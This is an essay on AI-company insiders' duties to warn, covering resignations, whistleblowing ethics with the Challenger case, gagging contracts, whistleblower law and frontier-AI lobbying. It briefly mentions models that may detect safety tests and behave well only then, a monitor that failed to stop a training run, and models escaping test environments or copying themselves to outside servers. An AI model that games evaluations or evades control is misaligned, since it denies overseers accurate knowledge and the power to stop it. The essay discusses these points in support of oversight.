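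In the same week, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay about the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes her argument that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, and that advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. The advertising plan was already public, but a consumer regulator could start work from her argument about the harm.

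David Robinson gave outsiders more that they can check in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which The Atlantic published on October 3, 2026. The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework (its rules for testing and handling dangerous capabilities) and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He told NPR that this had worked well for chatbots but was far too loose for agents that act in the world (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

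Some of Robinson's claims are easy to test. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, and the company could refute that by naming one. The Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, paraphrases his account of a training run that went wrong after the Hugging Face attack. Monitoring software raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. That account would help an inspector decide what to ask first. Robinson also doubts the tests whose results he used to write up. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* describes his worry that models may recognise a safety test and behave well only while it lasts. His doubts are a reason to trust the reports less, because he oversaw them.

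He was much vaguer about likelihood. He told NPR that loss of control worried him most, but that he thought it was "still a little ways out", which could mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. A company's culture is also harder to inspect than its logs. OpenAI did not directly answer the charge about culture. In a statement quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, it said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

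The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions from people who know the company. Miles Brundage, once a senior policy researcher there, regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment, because it had given "license to sloppiness". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the practice had been a massive success, and that if further scaling is now too dangerous, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment. Joshua Achiam, who had worked alongside Robinson, called the core of his criticism "substantial and correct". Mowshowitz thought that even the culture Robinson wanted would be inadequate for superintelligence. Because Robinson had named a particular practice, all of them could argue about whether it works, while Sharma's readers could argue only about what he meant.

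Robinson's background may also have helped. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* found him a more reliable narrator than most because he was sceptical of both AI triumphalism and predictions of doom when he joined OpenAI. But he is not a programmer, so his testimony is stronger on how OpenAI prepares a launch than on whether anyone can align a superintelligence.

### Saying plainly what one believes

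Some people who work on AI hold back their opinions as well as their evidence. In his 2025 post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares accuses many of them of cowardice, especially in policy work. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, in a process that could start within three years.

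Soares gives two reasons for being blunt. Listeners notice shame, so a speaker who seems embarrassed by a belief teaches them to treat it as embarrassing. They also become suspicious when a frightening belief comes with a timid proposal. His example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares describes it as more or less a request for annual safety reports from companies, and says people who really expected everyone to die would ask for much more. He thinks politicians therefore took it for an ordinary attempt to regulate a young industry and opposed it on those grounds.

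A friend of his who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that it was slightly too controversial and a weaker version might have passed. Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations. His better evidence comes from the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so publicly. Blunt speech evidently persuades some powerful people, but perhaps not enough for them to tell voters they agree.

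One commenter on the post thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience finds it strange, because people then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. Another warned that listeners have learned to ignore anyone who asks them to worry about a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Soares replied that he was not asking anyone to pretend to be certain, and that hardly anyone who has studied the question thinks the chance is tiny. Another commenter knew educated sceptics who put the chance at 1% or less.

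Whether or not bluntness persuades, the better reason for it is that an insider who expects extinction but talks only about terrorists misleads people about what he believes, and they may be relying on his words to decide how much regulation to support. Being candid about his opinion is also easier for him than disclosing company information, since his opinion is not a trade secret. But by September 2026, many insiders, including Hubinger, had met Soares's standard for candour. One of Soares's examples of a courageous statement is that all AI companies should ideally shut down, but that the speaker is building AI anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. People who hear this learn what the speaker thinks, but nothing about what his company has done recently.

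### When an employee may go public, and when she must

The philosopher Richard De George worked out the best-known conditions for whistleblowing in the early 1980s, partly by thinking about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. On his account, an employee may go public when three conditions hold:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to its workers or the public.
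2. She has reported the threat to her immediate superior and made her moral concern clear.
3. Her superior has done nothing effective, and she has exhausted the other channels inside the company, up to the board.

Going public becomes a duty only if two further conditions hold:

4. She has, or can get, documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk she takes.

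De George treats whistleblowing as a way of preventing harm, so it makes sense for him to ask whether it will work. Michael Davis objected in a 1996 paper, *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, that this does not fit the people whom everyone regards as whistleblowers. They often speak after the harm is done, and they seldom prevent much. He based the duty on complicity instead. In his view, an employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone who can act for it, when:

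1. What she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation.
2. She belongs to that organisation voluntarily.
3. She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong.
4. She believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she does not go public.
5. She is justified in both of these beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

Davis holds that an employee who has helped to deceive the public must stop helping, even if she has no documents and people are unlikely to listen to her. But his theory places no duty on an employee who learns of a danger in a project she has no part in, whereas De George's may require her to speak.

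### Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. He worked on the O-rings, rubber seals that stopped hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. In July 1985 he warned his managers in a memo that a failed seal could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the evening of January 27, 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the launch of Challenger, he and his colleagues told NASA by teleconference not to fly below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA officials objected. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. Allan McDonald, the company's senior man at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so his boss signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

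Boisjoly was right to object, but it is much less clear whether he should have called a journalist that night. De George would probably have permitted the call, because Boisjoly had gone as far up the company as he could in one evening, but it is harder to say that De George would have required it. The engineers had also seen damage to the seals after a warm flight, which made their case less clear, and when NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". In the few hours left before the launch, a stranger who heard both sides might not have known whom to believe.

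Davis is more interested in what Boisjoly did afterwards. That February he testified to the presidential commission investigating the disaster and gave it his memos, against his employer's wishes. By then he could not save the crew. Davis argues that Thiokol was misleading the investigators about how it had made the decision, and that Boisjoly would have shared in this new wrong if he had kept quiet. A defender of De George can reply that the testimony did prevent harm, since NASA redesigned the joint before the shuttle flew again. This seems right, but Boisjoly would surely have owed the commission the truth even if NASA had already cancelled the shuttle, and Davis's theory explains why.

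Thiokol kept Boisjoly away from the redesign, and he soon left the company. It also demoted McDonald, but later promoted him and put him in charge of the redesign because members of Congress who objected to his treatment threatened the company's contracts.

### A skipped test and a general fear

Suppose an AI company has promised in its published safety policy to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An engineer finds that her manager has approved a release without the test. She complains to him, then to the head of safety and the board, but the release goes ahead. De George would permit her to go public, because a model that gives such help could do serious harm. If she has the message in which her manager waived the test, and a regulator can order the company to run the test, De George would probably require her to go public.

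Davis would reach the same result more directly if she had worked on the release, because the company is letting customers believe that it ran the test, and her work makes the deception possible. If she builds billing software and saw the message by accident, under his theory she is free to say nothing. That is hard to accept, since reporting what she saw would take an hour and she may be the only person willing to do it.

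De George's third condition can be hard to meet in practice. In a 2024 discussion of Anthropic's anonymous line for reporting breaches of its safety policy, an employee explained that reports went by default to the officer in charge of the policy, but that worried staff could instead go to Daniela Amodei, a board member and the chief executive's sister. The employee offered to suggest adding another board member. An engineer with a complaint about the chief executive could reasonably decide that using such a channel would be futile and consider it exhausted.

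A colleague might have seen no skipped test but believe that the whole attempt to build superintelligence will probably end in disaster. He can complain to his manager, but the chief executive may have said much the same in public. He has no document that would convince an impartial observer, because experts who have read everything still disagree. Under De George's conditions, he is permitted to speak publicly but not obliged to.

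Davis's theory fits the colleague awkwardly. It applies to legitimate organisations that are doing something wrong, and he may think that a company racing to build superintelligence has no legitimate business at all. Also, if the danger proved unreal, the theory's last condition would mean he had never had a duty. The larger problem is that both theories concern revealing what an employee knows, and he mostly has a forecast. He might still know something worth revealing, such as an internal risk estimate far higher than the one his company gives the public. If so, his case becomes much like the engineer's. Otherwise he has to turn from disclosure to lobbying, refusing work or leaving.

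### Contracts that keep people quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it if they wanted to keep the shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and shared the details with Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. Soon after her report, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released most former staff from the promise. While the terms were secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing had no complaints or had promised not to voice them in order to keep their shares.

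Anthropic had used similar promises on a smaller scale. In mid-2024 Habryka wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, that the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. A co-founder replied that such terms had been standard in severance agreements, that Anthropic had never tied them to shares people already owned, and that it was removing them. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee answered that theirs had very explicitly forbidden it. Another commenter defended the company, saying that such clauses are common in severance letters and that someone who refuses to sign usually loses a few weeks' pay. The pressure to sign was weaker than at OpenAI, but the public was just as uninformed.

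In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), thirteen current and former employees of frontier companies asked AI companies to adopt four principles. First, companies would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding money people had earned. Second, they would give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Third, they would support open criticism, including to the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. Fourth, they would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first.

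Seven signatories gave their names, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked at a frontier company. All four signatories then working at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

Sharma's footnote shows how much the first principle leaves out. He was free to criticise Anthropic when he left, but not to publish the documents that would have explained his criticism. If companies drop their bans on criticism but keep their ordinary confidentiality rules, they can expect more resignation letters like his.

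### What the law protects

The Right to Warn signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who reports fraud can usually claim protection, but one who reports that a model is dangerous often cannot if her company broke no rule in building it.

California partly closed this gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A risk counts as catastrophic if, roughly, a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously through an internal channel and give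 them monthly updates on the company's response.

A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself from August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would cover reports of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and employers could not make staff sign the protection away. Neither chamber had passed it by the end of 2025, and it does not appear to have become law since.

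| Rule | Who could use it | A danger that breaks no law | Going to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Covered if specific and substantial | Not covered |
| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors and former staff | Mostly not covered, except where conduct defeats the purpose of a rule | Covered if official channels fail or the danger is imminent |
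| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors | Covered if substantial and specific | Not covered |

SB 53 protects the engineer with the skipped test fairly well if safety is part of her job. Large developers must follow the safety policies they publish, so the company has probably broken the law as well as created a danger by skipping the test. The statute would protect her if she wrote to the state's attorney general, but not if she went to The Atlantic. A capabilities researcher who saw the same message gets no protection from SB 53 and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires a suspected breach of the law. The colleague who fears the whole enterprise has almost no protection, because a danger he cannot tie to a particular model or decision is unlikely to count as specific.

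### The case against expecting disclosure

Attackers can learn how to break into other systems from a description of how a model broke out of its test environment. Details of a frightening new capability may also reveal how the company trained the model, which helps rivals catch up and speeds up the race. These are good reasons to keep technical details out of the newspapers, but not to keep them from a regulator who can hold them securely or to hide the fact that a test failed.

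The danger of retaliation is harder to answer. A law against it usually helps an employee only after she has lost her job and hired a lawyer, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in a dispute over information is unlikely to have reassured anyone. De George's fifth condition allows for this by weighing the chance of success against the employee's own risk. On his view, an employee with no legal protection may therefore have no duty to go public, even though the danger to everyone else is the same.

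Another objection is that asking more of people who warn will lead fewer people to warn. If a researcher says on a podcast that AI might kill everyone, people will tell him to publish his evidence or resign, while nobody bothers a colleague who says nothing. Speaking out is already uncomfortable, and demands that fall only on people who speak make silence more attractive. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reports that Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the scrutiny he expected, which foreign media interpreted as a response to claims that the resignations were an organised campaign.

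This is a serious objection to shaming people who give warnings, but a weaker one to the duty itself. The engineer should report the skipped test because she knows about it, whether or not she has ever given an interview, and so should any colleague who saw the same message. Critics who want more disclosure would therefore do better to ask everyone who works on a release what they saw than to single out the few who have admitted to being worried. So far the criticism has not stopped the warnings, and Robinson began his essay by admitting that resignations like his had become a cliché. But nobody can count the people who considered speaking out and decided against it.

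Even people with good motives can do harm when each of them decides alone, because the most mistaken person in effect decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. For example, 20 employees might know about a security flaw that would be harmful to publish, and each might have a 5% chance of wrongly judging that publishing it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance that at least one of them leaks it.

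The remedy is for people to check with others before they act. If a leak required three of the 20 to make the same mistake, the chance of one would fall below 8%. A regulator is a better check than colleagues, who hold the same shares and fear the same managers, and so may all be wrong in the same direction. Silence is also easier to reverse than a leak, since an employee who has kept quiet can still publish later.

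None of this would have given Boisjoly a reason to doubt himself, because he had checked with the other engineers who understood the seals and they agreed with him. The curse is a good reason for an insider to hesitate before deciding alone to publish the details of an attack, but it is a poor excuse for engineers who have compared notes, reached the same conclusion and told no one outside the company.

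## Pressing for regulation

An engineer who reports a skipped safety test needs someone with the power to make the company run it. By the end of November 2026 Congress had still not passed a law on the dangers of frontier AI, and the main state laws did little more than require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. An insider who thinks this is too little can press for more, and the argument that she should has four premises:

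1. No company can remove the danger alone, because its rivals will carry on if it slows down.
2. Only binding rules hold every company to the same standard.
3. Insiders have unusual influence with lawmakers.
4. People who warn of a grave danger should use any unusual influence they have over the remedy.

If all four are true, insiders who warn about AI should press for binding rules.

### How far the argument goes

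When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that without the law, labs "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". This is plausible, since a company that spends two months testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. But a company can control some dangers on its own. OpenAI did not need a law to build a test environment that its agents could not escape, so an executive's call for regulation answers only some complaints.

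A law also binds only companies its government can reach. An American statute could hold OpenAI and Anthropic to one standard without binding a laboratory in Beijing. In his testimony on openparliament.ca, David Krueger suggested controlling computer chips instead, since no developer anywhere could keep up the present pace without huge numbers of them. Even a binding rule may require very little of developers. California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), the law does not itself oblige any developer to hire one.

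Some evidence suggests that insiders have influence. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic "jolted awake" some members of Congress. Gold's sources thought only one safety bill had a chance before 2027, a plan by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. In October, Newsquawk relayed a report by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. If Punchbowl's unnamed sources are right, one company can delay a bill that the majority leader wants.

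Alarming or delaying lawmakers is easier than getting a law enacted. In 2024 more than a hundred current and former employees of frontier AI companies asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign the safety bill SB 1047, but he vetoed it. Some developers also have far more influence than others. A junior researcher can sign a letter or talk to a legislator's staff, while her employer has a lobbying department and can draft the bill.

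Even if all four premises are true, they do not show which rules an insider should press for. A company could lobby hard for a weak law and still claim to have done what the argument requires.

### What the companies said and what they lobbied for

Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable AI models. Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. The bill would have required more than the annual safety reports that Soares remembers. Developers of the largest models would have had to follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill would slow innovation. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, both former OpenAI employees,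 pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. Google and Meta also opposed it.

A company can reasonably prefer federal AI rules to state ones if it then presses for federal rules. But by March 2025, the leading companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies for growth and for beating China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). That month, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws without proposing a strict federal law to replace them.

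Anthropic was more consistent. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and the company lobbied members to vote against the ban. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that this angered White House officials. Dario Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times and said that without a federal plan it would leave the country with no state or federal rules, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*.

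OpenAI changed its position in September 2026, when its head of global affairs called for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do, and for continued state legislation until Congress acted (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The company backed four California bills that day, including SB 813. It admitted that "some of these bills we did not endorse in the past" and said a recent jump in capabilities had changed its mind, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Lehane's post did not name a federal bill for Congress to pass. In Massachusetts that year, Anthropic supported a safety bill and OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

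| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Asked for changes and got many of them, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but never endorsed it | Opposed it | The governor vetoed it |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, Congress, 2025 | Lobbied against it | Had asked for relief from state laws | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Endorsed it before it passed | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European standards instead | In force since January 2026 |
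| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | A co-founder criticised an early version as too broad; the company welcomed the final one | Welcomed the final version | The governor signed it after negotiating it down to roughly the level of SB 53 |
| SB 813, California, 2026 | Took no part in OpenAI's announcement | Endorsed it | The governor signed it |
| Massachusetts bill, 2026 | Supported it | Objected to its AI provisions | Before a conference committee when PYMNTS reported on it |

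OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* now names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as frameworks that states should align around. The company may have changed its mind as models became more dangerous, and there is nothing wrong with that. But it would also make sense for a company to resist a rule until it becomes law, and then ask other states to copy it so that they don't write a stricter one. OpenAI's request that Massachusetts consider a requirement like the one in Illinois fits this second explanation slightly better.

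People and companies in the industry have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports candidates who favour lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of its main donors. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group on the other side. Meta put $65 million into politics and then took back $25 million of it, according to a journalist's post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

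### Amodei's case for starting small

Amodei explained his approach to regulation in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He asked readers to imagine that 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. He wrote that a competent security official would probably call this the most serious national security threat in a century. He thought AI with comparable abilities could be one or two years away, though it might take much longer.

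Still, he wanted governments to begin with laws that make companies disclose their tests and safety practices. Unlike a company's voluntary measures, a law can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks, and he granted that the doubters might be right. Rules for a fast-changing technology often backfire, and extreme demands provoke a backlash that makes later rules harder to pass. Disclosure imposes little burden and produces evidence that lawmakers can use to write stricter rules for the dangers that turn out to be real.

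Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees that several early bills would have covered models that were too small, and that governments should intervene as surgically as possible, "provided you still do enough to get the job done". He thinks Amodei's proposals don't do enough. In his view, Amodei tells readers that AI might kill everyone and then warns them against asking for anything too burdensome. He also complains that Anthropic used the argument for surgical rules against SB 1047, which he considered surgical already.

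The criticism is strongest on timing. A modest first step makes sense if there will be time for another. A government can, for example, tighten food labeling rules after a few years of data. But California's legislators introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the weaker SB 53 took effect almost two years later. Someone who thinks that AI more capable than any Nobel laureate could arrive in one or two years should therefore expect the first law to be the only one that matters. Amodei can reply that he may be wrong about the date, and that a bill that fails protects nobody. This is a good reason to accept a modest law when nothing better can pass, but it doesn't do much to justify asking only for a modest law at the start.

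By June Anthropic was calling for stronger rules, saying that "it is time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation" (Quartz, 2026). The framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month would cover developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. They would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and hire independent evaluators, who could publish their criticisms. The framework also set out ways, some through the courts, for an agency to stop dangerous models. Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework".

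### The draft bill that Anthropic circulated

On October 16 Politico published the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July.

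| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping a model | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or a significant risk of catastrophe | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Several options, including an agency or a court | The Secretary of Commerce, whose order the company can challenge | A federal court in Washington, D.C., if Commerce asks |
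| Evaluators | Published standards and perhaps licences | Licences from Commerce | Registration, with no licence |
| State laws | Congress may override some if the federal law is strong enough | No new state duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports | Much the same, plus a clause about state orders to halt a model |

Wiblin says that to halt a training run, the Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to that one court. The government would have to explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and show that nothing less restrictive would prevent it. The judge would decide without deferring to the department. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its case again to renew it.

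News reports confirm the main elements. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the danger must meet the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as in SB 53, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the company, its users and the public. The draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

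Some of the complaints apply equally to the rival bill. Wiblin doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as a "present or impending" risk, but Rep. Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same phrase. Orders under that bill also expire, after 45 or 90 days, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The important difference is that under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could stop a model and defend the decision afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model could keep running until a judge had heard the case. Even a few days' delay might matter if a model were already copying itself onto outside servers.

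The draft would also replace most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Its most disputed clause concerns states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim reads the draft as intended to remove that power. Wiblin noticed that the clause is not connected to the part that overrides state law, so states would keep the power unless someone corrected the drafting. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have already asked a court to bar further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards.

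Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote the company's defence, most of which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces. Cimino said the draft turned the June framework into legislative language so that a few offices could comment, and left out ideas that were not ready. He wanted courts to guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, but without setting the bar so high that nobody could use that power. He pointed to additions since the summer, such as letting a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic promised to rewrite one part, the language on state law, which Cimino called "not precise enough".

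Anthropic had reason to fear that the government would abuse its powers. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered. He thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly in its emergency powers and in the Commerce Department's authority to write rules. Those are also the powers that a hostile president could most easily use against one company.

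This explains the draft better than it justifies it. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, which would keep the judge as a check on the president without leaving the decision to a single official. Anthropic, by its own June standard, should not have asked Congress to override state laws in return for this bill, because the draft does not require licensing and allows a halt only when the danger is imminent. Cimino's promised revisions would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model, but it is unclear whether they would let a state order the shutdown.

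### Companies that write their own rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which people now call regulatory capture. One form is a rule that large firms can afford to follow and small ones cannot. This concern is a weak objection to the recent federal proposals, because their heaviest duties fall on the companies that helped shape them. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires continuing independent assessment only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

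Capture can also produce a law that looks strict but does little. Suppose ten firms offer to evaluate AI models and one is known to be lenient. If companies can choose and pay their own evaluator, the lenient firm will get the business and the other nine will have to relax their standards or close. Anthropic's draft forbids payments that depend on the result, but a lenient evaluator can still expect to be hired again. Bullock predicted that evaluators without licences would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". In June Anthropic had warned against this and suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign them at random.

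OpenAI's proposals raise a similar worry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's June 2026 plan, found that the plan gave much more detail on how federal law would displace state law than on how anyone would measure dangerous capabilities. If Congress passed such a plan as written, the states would lose their powers at once, but the system meant to replace them could not start working until someone designed the necessary tests.

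Lawmakers should listen to the companies, which know most about what their models do, but the companies should be open about their interests and support rules even when doing so goes against those interests. Anthropic did this when it fought the ten-year ban and angered the White House. Supporting SB 53 was a smaller sacrifice, since Anthropic already published much of what the law required. But a rule that requires little change can still be useful. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that the company said the law keeps commitments to openness from being "abandoned quietly later". Anthropic was less open about the federal draft. It had published the framework, but most of its staff and the public could not compare the two until Politico obtained a copy of the draft.

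A company that is open about its interests is still not neutral. If a pharmaceutical company discloses that it paid for a drug trial, regulators will still want another trial. Legislators who receive a draft from an AI company should likewise ask people with no financial stake in the company what the draft leaves out.

### Expertise and private money

A researcher who can explain how a model escaped its test environment may know nothing about constitutional law or how a licensing rule would affect hospitals. She is an authority on whether the escape could happen again, but not on how much economic growth a country should give up to make that less likely. Legislators may defer to her on both questions because they cannot tell where her expertise ends.

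The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes experts who argue for one policy from those who set out the options and what each would do. The second role suits an insider who has good evidence but no firm view on the law. But an insider who does prefer one option should be free to say so, because researchers keep their rights as citizens and a legislator who asks what she would do deserves an answer. She can tell him separately that the current model failed its tests, that she expects the next one to fail them too, and that she thinks the state should require a licence, so that he can accept the first two claims even if he rejects the third.

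Political donations are harder to defend, because they give influence to people with money, regardless of what they know. The harm does not depend on which side is right. Even a voter who wants strict regulation has reason to mind if a candidate supports it because an AI company pays for her advertising, since the company may want something else next year. Anthropic can say that Leading the Future would have gone unopposed without its spending, and that it was far outspent, with $20 million against $125 million. This is a fair defence of matching an opponent, but it also gives each side a reason to spend more, and it does not establish a duty to give. Such a duty would fall mainly on people who own a lot of AI stock, whose influence most needs a limit. An insider can fulfil any duty to press for regulation by testifying or publishing evidence, which others can check and answer.

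### Whether a bad law is worse than none

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought that Anthropic's draft would leave people less protected against catastrophe than existing law does. Bullock was more sympathetic, but the two were comparing the draft with different things. It was an improvement on a company's voluntary promises, since it would have required independent evaluation and good security, but it could have protected people less than the laws of California, New York and Illinois, plus whatever those states might pass next.

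Having no federal law is also risky. The June suspension came about because the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from one of Anthropic's models. The Institute for Law & AI sees this as a sign that Congress urgently needs to act, because without a statute the executive will improvise. An improvised order can restrict a company that has annoyed the president while leaving a more reckless one alone.

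A weak federal law does the most damage when it also bans state action. Without the ban, Congress or a state could later add to a law that only required companies to publish test results. Hashim notes that Anthropic's draft never allowed Commerce to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* sensibly proposes that a federal law that fails certain minimum conditions should not override any state law on frontier AI.

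Events gave some support to people who preferred to wait. Mowshowitz had objected in October to making concessions to a Congress that was about to change hands. In November Democrats won both chambers, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve stricter state laws, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text had not appeared. Nobody could have been sure of the election result in October, and the revised bill may still fail.

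### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

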